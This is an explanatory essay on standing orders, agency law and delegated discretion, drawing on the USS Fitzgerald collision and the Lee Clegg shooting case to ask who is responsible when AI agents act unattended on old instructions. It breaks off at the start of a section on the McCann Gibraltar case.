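# Standing orders and delegated discretion as precedents for AI agents that act unattended

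## How authority given in advance works

A standing order is an instruction given in advance that applies every time a stated condition occurs, until someone withdraws it or it lapses. Ship captains leave standing orders for the officers who keep watch at night, hospitals issue them so that nurses can treat patients whom no doctor has yet seen, and bank customers use them to pay rent. In each case, a person or a machine acts on a decision that someone made earlier. Companies and private users now give the same kind of instructions to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to act on someone's behalf, often over many steps.

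Many of the resulting acts are unattended, meaning no person chooses, approves or watches them as they happen. Suppose a purchasing manager tells an AI agent in February to cancel the contract of any packaging supplier that misses three deliveries in a quarter. In September the manager moves to another department. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday in November, the agent counts a third missed delivery and sends one supplier a cancellation notice. The supplier's lorry had arrived that week, but the warehouse was shut for stocktaking and a clerk logged the delivery as missed.

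It is hard to say who cancelled the contract. The manager wrote the instruction but knew nothing about this delivery. The notice carries the company's name, though nobody at the company decided to send it. The firm that built the agent has never heard of the supplier. The agent did the counting and sent the notice, but it cannot pay damages or be dismissed.

In this case, the company is the principal, the person or body that authorizes the act. The AI agent is the delegate, the person or system that carries out the act under the principal's authority. The third missed delivery is the trigger, meaning the condition, event or time that brings the standing order into effect.

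### How much an instruction leaves to judge

Instructions differ in their delegated discretion, which is how much they leave the recipient to judge whether or how to act. A customer who orders a bank to send $900 to a landlord on the first of every month leaves almost none, because the customer has fixed the date, amount and payee. A hospital order to give a certain vaccine to every adult who has no medical reason against it also fixes the act, but a nurse must judge whether each patient qualifies. A captain who tells the watch officer to keep the ship safe and then goes to bed delegates much more discretion, because the officer must decide both when to act and what to do.

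The trigger of an instruction often leaves room for discretion that is easy to overlook. The instruction about suppliers seems to belong near the bank's end because it specifies a number, three, but someone or something still has to decide whether "misses" covers a lorry turned away from a locked warehouse. The manager probably never noticed leaving that decision to anyone.

More careful drafting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that lawyers and computer scientists have run into the same obstacle, which they call under-specification. In any complicated setting, nobody can list every acceptable act or every limit in advance. One of their examples is a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. An instruction to buy at the best available price helps little when a bird flu outbreak has made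 every price absurd, because the delegate must still choose between paying that price and buying no eggs.

### Actual, implied and apparent authority

The law of agency determines when one person's acts bind another, so its rules deal directly with gaps in instructions. Lawyers call the delegate an "agent", but Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in that sense. The rules therefore apply to people and organisations, and extend to AI systems only by analogy. The American rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a summary of the law that judges often cite although no legislature enacted it.

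A delegate has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. This authority covers what the principal explicitly directed (express authority) and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives (implied authority). Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a set of American teaching materials, gives the example of someone told to drive a package across the country, who may buy petrol on the principal's behalf even though nobody mentioned it.

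Two court cases show the limits of implied authority. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, which Open Casebook also describes, a lawyer whom a client had hired for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so. In *Dye v. Tamko*, covered in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), roofers opened packages of shingles with contract terms, including an arbitration clause, printed on the wrapping. The court held the homeowners to those terms, since someone who hires a roofer to lay shingles must expect the roofer to open the package. Neither the client nor the homeowners had read the terms, but the cases differed in how closely accepting them was tied to the work the agent was hired to do.

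Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes actual authority, which depends on the delegate's reasonable belief, from apparent authority, which depends on the third party's. In both cases the belief must be traceable to the principal. If the manufacturer had told its suppliers to treat every notice from the purchasing address as final, a supplier could rely on a cancellation that the manager had privately forbidden.

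### Approval after the act

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification, and it has the same effect as if the delegate had held actual authority. In *Ratification*, the law professor Deborah DeMott explains that the conditions are strict because the approval comes late. The principal must know all the material facts and must assent to a specific act. In *Siener v. Zeff*, one of DeMott's examples, an attorney settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other side's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court found that this did not clearly follow, because nothing the client signed mentioned approving the settlement.

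The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, similarly requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. A manager who clicks "approve all" on a list of 400 overnight actions without reading it has a weak claim under that standard to have ratified any of them. DeMott notes, however, that courts may infer consent from silence when a principal keeps the benefit of the act, or when past dealings have led the third party to read silence as agreement.

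Principals can also abuse ratification. A principal who learns on Monday that a delegate bought too much cardboard on Saturday can watch the price before deciding whether to honour the deal. DeMott compares this to a free option at the expense of the seller, who may have turned other buyers away in the meantime.

After-the-fact authentication is a responsible person's signed acceptance or rejection of an act already done under a standing order. For example, a hospital doctor may sign the record of a drug that a nurse gave overnight under such an order. The signature is used to catch mistakes. It does not authorize the act, because the nurse already had authority to give the drug.

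### Why the age of an instruction matters

Under the Restatement's central rule, section 2.02, a delegate may do what it reasonably understands the principal to want "when the agent determines how to act". Authority therefore depends on the delegate's reasonable understanding at that moment, which for a standing order may come months after the principal gave the instruction.

A human clerk could have handled the cancelled contract instead of the AI agent. In June the company's only other packaging supplier went bankrupt. A clerk who knows this in November can hardly believe that the company still wants to cut off its last source of boxes over three late lorries. Under section 3.09, that clerk no longer has authority to cancel, even though nobody withdrew or reworded the instruction. A clerk who had no way of knowing about the bankruptcy would still have authority, and the cancellation would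 bind the company. A delegate's authority therefore depends partly on what the delegate knows or ought to notice.

A simple program that compares a count with the number three doesn't apply anything like this test. An AI agent might do better if somebody has given it access to news of the bankruptcy and it connects that news with an instruction about late deliveries, but neither is guaranteed.

The rule also puts human delegates in an awkward position. They have a duty under section 8.09 to obey lawful instructions, and a duty to stay within their authority. A clerk who decides too readily that the company must have changed its mind is disobedient, while one who never considers the possibility may act without authority. The usual solution is to stop and escalate the decision to the principal or another person with authority. That works only if somebody is there to answer, and at 3 a.m. on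 a Sunday the clerk may have to choose between waking a director and letting the notice wait until Monday. Such a delay does little harm with a supply contract but can do a great deal on a ship.

### How authority ends

Authority is revoked when the principal withdraws it, and lapses when time, death or changed circumstances end it. The principal can ordinarily revoke it at any time, even after promising not to, though the Restatement makes exceptions for powers that secure a debt and for certain shareholder votes. The delegate can also give up the authority.

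Revocation takes effect only when the delegate has notice of it, so a letter still in the post does not end the delegate's authority. Likewise, when an individual principal dies, the delegate keeps its authority until it learns of the death. These rules protect delegates who act in good faith and make the principal responsible for ensuring that a withdrawal reaches them. If changed circumstances end the authority, however, the delegate must recognise this without being told.

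Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. A supplier who has dealt with the same purchasing address for years may keep trusting it after the company has revoked the delegate's authority, as long as that trust remains reasonable. A principal who wants to end an arrangement completely has to tell both the delegate and the people who deal with the delegate.

An organisation's instructions can also continue after the only person who remembers their purpose has moved on. In the cancelled contract, the principal is the company, which did not die, lose capacity or change its mind when the purchasing manager changed jobs, so the instruction stayed in effect.

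Sub-delegation occurs when a delegate passes its authority to someone or something else. Under section 3.15, a delegate may appoint a sub-delegate only if it has authority to do so, and it remains responsible to the principal for what the sub-delegate does.

### Responsibility, liability and blame

People often use "responsibility", "liability" and "blame" interchangeably, but under standing orders one can apply without the others. Responsibility means having to explain an act and usually put it right. Liability means being legally bound to pay or be punished for it. Blame is a judgement that someone behaved worse than they should have.

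An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully and so is not to blame. In the supplier's case, the company may owe damages and the head of purchasing may have to explain the incident to the board, while any blame may belong mostly to the clerk who logged a locked gate as a missed delivery. Perhaps nobody behaved badly, because the instruction may have been sensible in February and the clerk's form may have had no way to record that the company was at fault.

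Liability can also influence delegates before they act. Riedl and Desai imagine a person told to spend at most $100 to send a document overnight. If that person spent $150, they would owe the principal the extra $50, and people who know this tend to check the limit. Riedl and Desai observe that human delegates can face financial and even criminal penalties but software agents cannot, so any deterrent has to act on the people and companies around the software.

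### What AI agents do unattended at the end of 2026

Consumers can now give this kind of authority to an AI assistant. OpenAI extended its Dots assistants to $20-a-month subscribers in December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases within the accounts a user has connected, without waiting for a request each time.

In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a small computer that starts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, five times a day to work on eight software projects. Claude Code sorts bug reports, repairs failing builds and writes features that Holloran requested the night before. Holloran then reviews and merges the changes. The merge is an approval gate, a step that requires a person's agreement, so the agents work unattended but Holloran decides whether to accept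 their work.

In most such systems, designers still specify the objective and the stopping rules in advance, and a schedule or fixed trigger starts each run (Shkolnikov, *Artificial Id*, 2026). *Building always-on agents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns a looser arrangement, in which agents run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Other arrangements expire automatically. Recurring tasks in Claude Code now run for 30 days, up from seven, provided the session and the computer stay on (Zeitgeistish, *Claude Code lässt geplante Aufgaben jetzt 30 Tage laufen, statt 7*, 2026).

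The tasks have also grown longer. The evaluation group METR scores each task by how long human testers took to finish it. Its original plot showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. These lengths measure a task's difficulty in human working time, not how long an agent can safely run alone. The gains have come chiefly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

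Results on tasks that call for judgement were weaker. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing research is very different from noticing that a supplier has become irreplaceable, so the result is only weak evidence about the second task. Still, it gives a reason for caution about instructions near the captain's end of the scale, which rely mostly on the delegate's judgement.

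### Six questions for every case

The question of who cancelled the contract has no single answer, so it is more useful to ask six narrower questions. These apply equally to a ship, a hospital ward or a bank.

1. **Who authorised the act?** The purchasing manager did, on the company's behalf, nine months earlier and without this supplier in mind.
2. **Who judged that the trigger had occurred?** The AI agent did the counting, but it relied on a clerk's entry in the warehouse log.
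3. **Who had to refuse or escalate?** Nobody. The instruction named no circumstances in which the agent should stop and ask.
4. **Who answers for the act?** The company answers to the supplier. Inside the company the matter is unclear, because the manager has moved and nobody took over the instruction.
5. **Who checks afterwards?** No one had that job, so the company will probably learn of the cancellation when the supplier telephones.
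6. **How does the authority end?** The manager set no end date, and the agent will apply the same rule to the next supplier unless somebody remembers that it exists.

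## A ship captain's standing orders: the USS Fitzgerald collision

A warship's captain has to sleep while the ship is under way, so somebody else must run it for part of every day. In the US Navy this is the officer of the deck, who stands watch on the bridge, is responsible for safe navigation and can change course or speed without asking first. The captain's standing orders set out how every officer of the deck should use that authority and when to call the captain. Night orders, which the captain leaves before going to bed, add instructions for that night.

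The destroyer USS Fitzgerald was sailing under such orders on 17 June 2017 when it collided with a container ship, the ACX Crystal, off the coast of Japan. Seven of the destroyer's sailors drowned. Its captain, Commander Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin, and nobody had woken him. ProPublica's *Blame Over Justice* puts the cabin 30 seconds' walk from the bridge.

### The orders and the rule behind them

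Benson's orders, which appear in Defense News' *The Drift* (2019), used the closest point of approach (CPA), the shortest distance at which two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed. The officer had to tell Benson about "any contact with a CPA of 6000 yards or less" (roughly three nautical miles). The report was due when the other ship was 10,000 yards away or 20 minutes before the closest point, whichever came first.

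The orders also required the officer of the deck (OOD) to plot every ship due to pass within 10,000 yards. Sailors in the combat information center, a separate room where they combine readings from radar and other sensors, had to plot the same ships independently. For situations outside the numerical limits, another order said, "The OOD is required to call the Commanding Officer when in doubt."

Benson therefore gave his officers two reasons to escalate. The reporting distance required little judgment once they had worked out where another ship was heading. They had to use their own judgment for almost every part of the duty to call when in doubt, including deciding whether they were in doubt.

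A captain who hands over the ship for the night remains responsible for it. *The Commanding Officer* (2002), section 700.802 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, makes a captain's responsibility "absolute" unless a competent authority lifts it. The captain may delegate authority "for the execution of details", but this "shall in no way relieve the commanding officer" of responsibility for the safety of the whole command. A parallel section applies to the masters of the Navy's Military Sealift Command ships. A pilot who comes aboard to guide the ship is "merely an adviser" to the captain, except in the Panama Canal, where the pilot takes control.

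### The night of 17 June

The crew had begun work at 06:00 the previous morning and spent the day on ammunition loading, helicopter landings and small-boat trips. Benson left the bridge at about 23:00. The executive officer, who is second in command, and the navigator left five minutes later. Lieutenant (junior grade) Sarah Coppock remained in charge as officer of the deck. By 23:45 the ship was travelling at 20 knots.

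The timeline of the night in a US Navy report dated 23 October 2017 lists the following times when other ships came within three nautical miles of the Fitzgerald.

| Time | Ships near the Fitzgerald | Did anyone call the captain? |
|---|---|---|
| 23:50 | It overtakes one ship | No |
| 00:00 | Two ships are within three miles | No |
| 00:15 | It passes one ship | No |
| 00:34 | Four ships pass on the left, with a closest approach of 1,500 yards | Yes |
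| 00:58 | Three ships pass on the left | No |
| 01:08 | It crosses the bow of one ship at about 650 yards and passes two others | No |
| 01:25 | The ACX Crystal is three miles away on the right and closing | No |

At 01:10 the Crystal was 11 nautical miles away, ahead and to the right. The Fitzgerald had to give way because the Crystal was crossing from its right. The Fitzgerald's sailors tried and failed to start a radar track on the Crystal. At 01:17 Coppock plotted a ship that she took to be the Crystal and calculated that it would pass 1,500 yards away.

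Coppock's assistant, the junior officer of the deck, sighted the Crystal at 01:20 and reported that its course would cross theirs. Two minutes later the assistant recommended slowing down. Coppock replied that slowing would complicate the picture.

By 01:25 Coppock could see the Crystal closing fast. She ordered a turn to the right at 01:27, cancelled it within a minute, and ordered full speed and a sharp turn to the left. Nobody carried out those orders until 01:29, when a more senior sailor took the helm. The Crystal struck at 01:30:34 and opened a hole of about 13 by 17 feet, flooding a compartment where sailors were sleeping. Nobody on the bridge had sounded the collision alarm or tried to reach the Crystal by radio.

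The impact also tore away the outer wall of Benson's cabin. Sailors broke down the door with a sledgehammer and a kettlebell and found him hanging from the side of the ship.

The Crystal's crew had done little better. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal*, faults the container ship's watch officer for detecting the destroyer late and doing too little to avoid it.

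### Why nobody woke the captain

Escalation was easier here than in cases where nobody is available to answer, because Benson was a short walk away. A call at 01:17 would have given him 13 minutes before the collision.

The distance rule depended on plotting each ship, which the watch mostly failed to do. Without a plot, an officer had no number to compare with 6,000 yards. The report on the Crystal fell due at 01:10, twenty minutes before the collision, at about the time the sailors failed to get a radar track on it. The Navy found that they had not worked out a course and speed for any of the ships that passed earlier, including the four that Coppock reported.

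The watch saw so little for several reasons. Sailors had left one radar in a setting meant for the open ocean, which filled the picture near the ship with clutter, and the switch in the combat information center for changing the setting was broken. The lookouts were watching only the left side, while the Crystal came from the right. Coppock did not consult the combat information center because its staff "had given her bad information in the past", according to an internal Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral Brian Fort and described in Military Times' *A warship doomed by 'confusion, indecision, and ultimately panic' on the bridge* (2019). The investigation also found that the bridge crew was exhausted.

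Poor information does not explain why Coppock didn't call the captain at 01:17, though. Her own estimate of 1,500 yards was a quarter of the reporting distance. Even if she had plotted the wrong ship, the orders required her to call about that one. She had reported ships passing at the same distance at 00:34, so she presumably knew the rule. She later admitted in court that she had broken the standing orders several times that night, according to Professional Mariner's *Former Fitzgerald officer pleads guilty to negligence in fatal collision*.

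The duty to call when in doubt failed for a different reason. Coppock at first mistook the Crystal for another ship that would pass farther away. The Japan Transport Safety Board likewise concluded that the destroyer's watch had probably been attending to a container ship on a parallel course. An officer who is confident but wrong has no doubt to report, and the same limit applies to any rule that tells a delegate, including an AI agent, to escalate when uncertain.

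The junior officer of the deck evidently had doubts, but the order made Coppock responsible for calling Benson. If Benson had also required a call whenever two officers on the bridge disagreed about a manoeuvre, that rule would have woken him at 01:22, eight minutes before the collision.

An officer who recognises the danger may still be reluctant to call the captain. A post on the blog Muskegon Pundit (2017) explains that an officer who has already let a ship come within 10,000 yards must admit to being late as well as ask for help, and may expect a rebuke. The longer the officer waits, the worse that admission becomes.

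There is little direct evidence that this happened on the Fitzgerald, and the call at 00:34 counts against it. But ProPublica reports that Benson's exacting standards sometimes made him difficult to work for. Fort found that the captain had been on the bridge between 22:00 and 06:00 only four times in 78 days at sea that spring, mostly under Benson's predecessor. Junior officers on such a ship could easily come to think that they were supposed to manage the night alone.

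The traffic may have mattered more. Between 23:50 and 01:08 the timeline has six occasions that called for a report, about one every 15 minutes. If Coppock had obeyed the order each time, Benson would hardly have slept, so in those waters his reporting distance conflicted with his plan to rest. The officers resolved the conflict by not calling him. Each ship that passed safely without a report probably made the next omission feel more normal.

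Commentators disagreed about how much weight to give this. Romeo Squared (2019), a personal blog, complains that most people asked why the crew had ignored the Navy's procedures, and few asked whether the procedures were a problem. It quotes the opposite view from Bryan McGrath, who wrote that "a young officer on the bridge ignored her commanding officer's orders". McGrath is right about what Coppock did, but the fact that officers broke the order five times in under 80 minutes, on a clear night with calm seas, also needs explaining.

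### What the Navy did to the officers

In August 2017 the Navy dismissed Benson; the executive officer, Commander Sean Babbitt; and the ship's most senior enlisted sailor, Master Chief Brice Baldwin. U.S. 7th Fleet's *Seventh Fleet announces USS Fitzgerald accountability determinations* (2017) cites Benson's "absolute accountability" for safe navigation and the other two men's inadequate leadership. Benson received a letter of reprimand. Babbitt and Baldwin received punitive letters of reprimand in early 2018, after an admiral found them derelict in their duties.

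In January 2018, when the matter seemed closed, the Navy charged four officers with crimes including negligent homicide. They were Benson; Coppock; Lieutenant Natalie Combs, who had been in charge of the combat information center; and Lieutenant Irian Woodley, who had been responsible there for tracking nearby ships.

Only Coppock was convicted. She pleaded guilty in May 2018 to dereliction of duty contributing to the seven deaths, and the judge reprimanded her and docked two-thirds of her pay for three months, according to the US Navy's *Special and General Courts-Martial Results for May 2018* (2018). An administrative board let Woodley stay in the service.

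The Navy dropped the homicide charge against Benson in June 2018. Senior admirals' actions then undermined the rest of the case. A military judge ruled that public statements by the Navy's two top officers gave the appearance of unlawful command influence, in which superiors push a trial towards a particular result. The judge later disqualified the admiral overseeing the prosecution. In April 2019 the Navy abandoned the remaining charges against Benson and Combs, as USNI News' *Navy Set to Drop All Criminal Charges Against Fitzgerald CO, Junior Officer* (2019) reported. Both received letters of censure, which are public reprimands without legal force. Benson retired on medical grounds that December and kept his rank.

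So no court decided whether a captain can be criminally liable for a collision that happens while he is asleep. Benson's lawyer, Justin Henderson, said the Navy had avoided testing the idea that captains are strictly liable, meaning liable even when they are not at fault, because it was "untenable, legally and factually".

### Whether a sleeping captain should answer for the ship

Benson defended himself in an 18-page reply to the censure, described in Navy Times' *Here's the Fitzgerald CO's side of the story* (2019). He argued that he had spent more than 12 hours on the bridge that day and that no captain can control everything all the time. The Navy had formally qualified everyone on watch. He had seen Coppock at work and thought her performance "stellar", and he had left a directive to call him. On this account, he did what a careful principal should do, and his delegates failed him.

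The Navy answered that Benson had made the important choices while he was awake. The censure letter, quoted in Navy Times' *In the aftermath of the Fitzgerald collision, months of legal fury end* (2019), refers to "a watch team you approved" and says he could have told the executive officer or the navigator to stay on the bridge. The ship's approved route also did not account for the local traffic lanes, and the NTSB named Benson's insufficient planning as a contributing cause. These criticisms apply even though he was asleep at 01:30. If a captain's responsibility ended when he fell asleep, he could avoid it by going to bed before the most dangerous part of a voyage.

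Benson's defense was stronger on the circumstances he had not chosen. He had commanded the ship for 35 days, and his superiors had postponed its training to fit in more missions. The censure letter faulted him for not revising his standing orders to allow for broken equipment. He replied that the ship had more than 2,100 recorded defects and that it was "neither reasonable nor useful to issue 2,100 temporary standing orders". That is a good answer about defects in general, but a weaker one about a fault in a radar control that helped the crew see nearby ships. Benson wrote, however, that nobody had told him the fault was hampering their work.

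Benson could in theory have refused to sail. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, told Congress that he would give a medal to a captain who did so. A former captain told ProPublica that refusing was "impossible" in practice, and Benson believed that the Navy would have sent the ship out under someone else.

Michael Junge, a retired captain who wrote a history of command accountability, argues that the Navy now holds captains accountable for far more than they have the authority to control. Section 700.802, however, assumes that a captain's authority is "commensurate with" the responsibility. When a captain lacks that authority, the admirals who set the schedule should share the responsibility. The NTSB took a similar view when it listed the Navy's poor oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue among the causes.

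A second collision suggests that the fact that Benson was asleep matters less than the objection implies. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had been on the bridge for four hours, and confusion began when the crew mishandled his order to divide steering and speed control between two sailors. Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, while Benson was never convicted.

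The best case against Benson rests on his decisions before 23:00 about who would stand watch, which route they would follow, and how often they would have to wake him. Those decisions justify removing him from command, but they are much weaker grounds for a homicide charge, because he had left qualified officers with a clear order to call him and they did not.

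## Rules of engagement: Private Clegg and the Yellow Card

A soldier at a roadblock who sees a car accelerating towards a colleague has perhaps two seconds to decide whether to shoot and nobody to ask, whereas the officer of the deck on the Fitzgerald had 13 minutes to call the captain. Armies therefore decide as much as they can in advance through rules of engagement, which are a commander's directives about when troops may use force, against whom and how much.

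US forces work under the Standing Rules of Engagement, a permanent set of rules that commanders add to for particular missions. Much of the text is secret, but *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for American military lawyers, describes the unclassified parts of the 2005 version. One purpose of the rules is to keep commanders in line with national policy when they cannot reach their superiors.

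### Who can loosen the American rules

A unit commander always has "the inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has chosen to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. Both terms also cover force or threats of force meant to stop US troops from doing their job.

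Troops of any rank have a great deal of discretion to judge whether an attack is imminent from the facts they have at the time, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Their response may be more intense than the attack, but it should not last longer or spread wider than it must to be decisive.

Once a senior authority has declared a force hostile, however, troops may attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. A soldier then has to judge whether a person belongs to that force instead of judging the person's conduct.

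For missions that go beyond self-defence, commanders may generally use reasonable force and any available weapon or tactic without asking first. "Supplemental measures" can change this default. Only the President, the Secretary of Defense and the combatant commanders, who run all US forces in a region such as the Middle East, can use these measures to permit a restricted weapon or tactic. Lower commanders can tighten the rules on their own authority but must ask before loosening them, and they must tell the Secretary if they tighten rules that the Secretary approved.

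These measures cannot remove a commander's right to defend the unit, although a commander may limit how individual members defend themselves. Corn (2016), a US Army lawyer, argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that the phrase "inherent right" has misled many soldiers into thinking they have a personal right that outranks orders. Corn holds that a soldier on duty uses force on the state's behalf, so the state can set the terms.

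One of Corn's examples is Lieutenant Michael Behenna, who had orders to release a detainee in Iraq but instead took him into the desert, questioned him at gunpoint without authority and shot him dead. Behenna told a court-martial in 2009 that the detainee had thrown a piece of concrete and lunged for the pistol. The court-martial convicted him, and a military appeals court held that he had lost the right to self-defence by starting an unlawful assault. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction. Corn thinks they were mistaken about self-defence because of what the standing rules themselves had taught them.

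### Permissions, limits and commands

Rules of engagement mix permissions, limits and commands. A permission to attack a declared enemy leaves a soldier free to hold fire. A limit, such as a ban on firing more rounds than necessary, never requires anyone to shoot. A command requires action, so a captain may be held accountable for failing to defend the ship.

British troops in Northern Ireland carried a summary of their rules, called the Yellow Card, which stated that they "may only open fire" in certain circumstances. A soldier told that he may fire only when someone's life is in danger can easily mistake that limit for permission to fire whenever someone's life is in danger. The difference became important after a shooting in Belfast.

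### Four shots on the Glen Road

On the night of 30 September 1990, Private Lee Clegg of the Parachute Regiment was on patrol in west Belfast when a stolen car approached. According to a student summary of *R v Clegg*, the car slowed at a checkpoint and then sped towards the soldiers with its headlights on full beam. A soldier shouted at the driver to stop, and all four members of Clegg's team opened fire. The shooting killed the driver, Martin Peake, and a passenger, Karen Reilly, who were both teenage joyriders.

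Clegg said he fired his first three shots at the windscreen and his fourth into the side of the car as it passed, because he thought the driver was about to kill another soldier, Private Aindow. The trial judge, who sat without a jury, accepted that the first three shots were defensive. But scientific evidence persuaded him that Clegg fired the fourth after the car had passed, and that it hit Reilly in the back. In June 1993 he convicted Clegg of murder, which carried a mandatory life sentence.

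The case went to the House of Lords, then the highest court for Northern Ireland. Clegg's lawyers wanted the court to treat excessive force by a soldier on duty as manslaughter rather than murder. Magrath (1995), in *Shooting of joyrider by soldier was murder*, reports that all five judges refused. Self-defence either succeeds or fails completely, so there was "no half-way house". Lord Lloyd accepted that Clegg could not have used moderate force, since he could only fire a high-velocity rifle or do nothing. The lower appeal court had thought a manslaughter verdict would be fairer, because Clegg had gone out that night to keep order and had no "evil motive". The Lords left any change to the law to Parliament, and a government review later proposed none.

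Many members of Parliament found the result absurd. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1995), Julian Brazier complained that the law had turned a dutiful soldier into a criminal in the half-second between his third and fourth shots. This is a strong argument for leniency, because few people could stop firing so precisely, but a weaker argument that Clegg was authorized to fire the fourth shot. He could lawfully shoot only while somebody was in danger, and on the judge's findings the danger ended when the car passed, so his permission ended without an officer having to withdraw it.

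### A card with no legal status

Under the Yellow Card, soldiers had to use the minimum force necessary and fire only as a last resort. They had to shout a warning if they could. They could shoot at someone who was committing or about to commit "an act likely to endanger life", provided that "there is no other way to prevent the danger". They had to aim each shot and fire no more rounds than necessary.

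Nicholas Soames, the armed forces minister, told Parliament that the Yellow Card "has no legal status" and could not create legal rights. The courts instead applied the ordinary law, under which anyone may use reasonable force to prevent a crime or protect another person. David Trimble, a Northern Irish MP, pointed out that the card was stricter than this law, so a soldier could break its rules without committing a crime. Andrew Robathan, an MP who had served in Belfast under the card, said he had always believed it was legally binding.

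Clegg's supporters thought the army had betrayed him. An article in The Independent claimed that he had obeyed the card "to the letter", only to learn on appeal that it had no legal status and needed amending. The wording did have a fault, and Northern Ireland's Lord Chief Justice asked the army to make clear that soldiers could not open fire merely because a car had injured someone. That fault may explain why, after the shooting, one soldier stamped on Aindow's leg to make it look as if the car had hit him. The patrol may have thought an injury would justify the shots.

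Even so, the card would not have helped Clegg on the facts the judge found in 1993. It allowed him to fire only if there was no other way to prevent the danger, and the danger had passed by the fourth shot. Soames made much the same point.

Brazier wanted Parliament to create a complete defence for any soldier who reasonably believed he was following the card. Soames replied that soldiers should obey the same criminal law as everyone else unless they clearly needed extra powers. Eric Martlew, an opposition MP, objected that the card was a classified document. His objection seems decisive, since Brazier's plan would have let the army write classified exceptions to the law of murder.

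The principle extends beyond Britain. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law, which publishes a handbook on drafting rules of engagement, advises that such rules may narrow what the law allows but never widen it.

### What became of the conviction

The government released Clegg on licence in July 1995, setting off some of the worst unrest in Northern Ireland for years, according to The Irish Times' *Ruling closes nine years of appeals, retrial and reviews*. In 1998 an appeal court quashed the murder conviction because new evidence suggested that the fourth bullet had entered the side of the car, as the Evidence-Based Justice Lab's *Lee Clegg* records. Clegg had said the same at his trial.

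The judge at the retrial acquitted Clegg of murder in March 1999, although the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the judge also found Clegg had lied in parts of his evidence. The judge convicted him of attempting to wound Peake, but the Court of Appeal overturned that conviction in January 2000. The Lords' ruling remained good law, but Clegg no longer stood convicted of any offence. Under that ruling, a half-second difference in when a soldier fires can decide whether he is doing his duty or committing murder. Applying it requires equally precise evidence, and the evidence in this case did not hold up.

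A soldier's liability can also last far longer than his orders. In *The King v Soldier F*, Lynch (2025) gave judgment on a former paratrooper charged with two murders and five attempted murders on Bloody Sunday, when soldiers shot civilians at a march in Derry in January 1972. Military police took statements from soldiers within hours, but the soldiers gave them under orders and without a legal caution. Under the law of the time, prosecutors could not use such a statement against the person who made it.

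The case against Soldier F therefore depended on the old statements of two comrades. One of them, Soldier G, had said in one statement that the man he shot was throwing nail bombs and in another that the man had a small rifle. Lynch acquitted Soldier F. The army had obtained prompt reports by compelling soldiers to talk, but the compulsion made the reports useless for prosecuting the men who gave them.

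Prosecutions in other old cases have succeeded. In 2022 a Belfast court convicted David Holden of manslaughter for shooting Aidan McAnespie in the back at a border checkpoint in 1988, according to AFP's *N.Ireland court finds British ex-soldier guilty of Troubles killing* (2022). A manslaughter conviction was possible because the judge found that Holden had been grossly negligent, whereas Clegg had fired deliberately.

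### Orders that a soldier must refuse

Nobody ordered Clegg to fire his fourth shot, but an order would not have protected him if the shot was plainly criminal. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 3-46 (3rd Edition)* (2018), a manual on legal support for military operations, requires service personnel to obey lawful orders and disobey manifestly unlawful ones. If an order is ambiguous, they must ask what it means. If it can be carried out either lawfully or unlawfully, they must choose the lawful way, so a vague order does not excuse a crime.

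*The Defence of Superior Orders in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict* (Green, 1993) traces the duty to customary law, which requires soldiers to disobey an order so clearly illegal that they knew, or ought to have known, it was unlawful. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* (Garraway, 1999) discusses a narrow exception in the treaty that created the court. Soldiers accused of a war crime can rely on an order as a defence only if they had a legal duty to obey it, did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The treaty treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

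The person giving orders also remains responsible, as a US Navy captain does. Under the British manual, commanders can be criminally liable for crimes they did not order if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

That test is harder to apply when a commander is far from his troops. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, of crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. Its appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

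### The planners at Gibraltar

Clegg's trial concerned what one man did in a few seconds. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided in September 1995, the European Court of Human Rights also examined events well before the shooting. It was judging whether a state had violated the right to life, so it could consider the actions of everyone who had prepared the operation.

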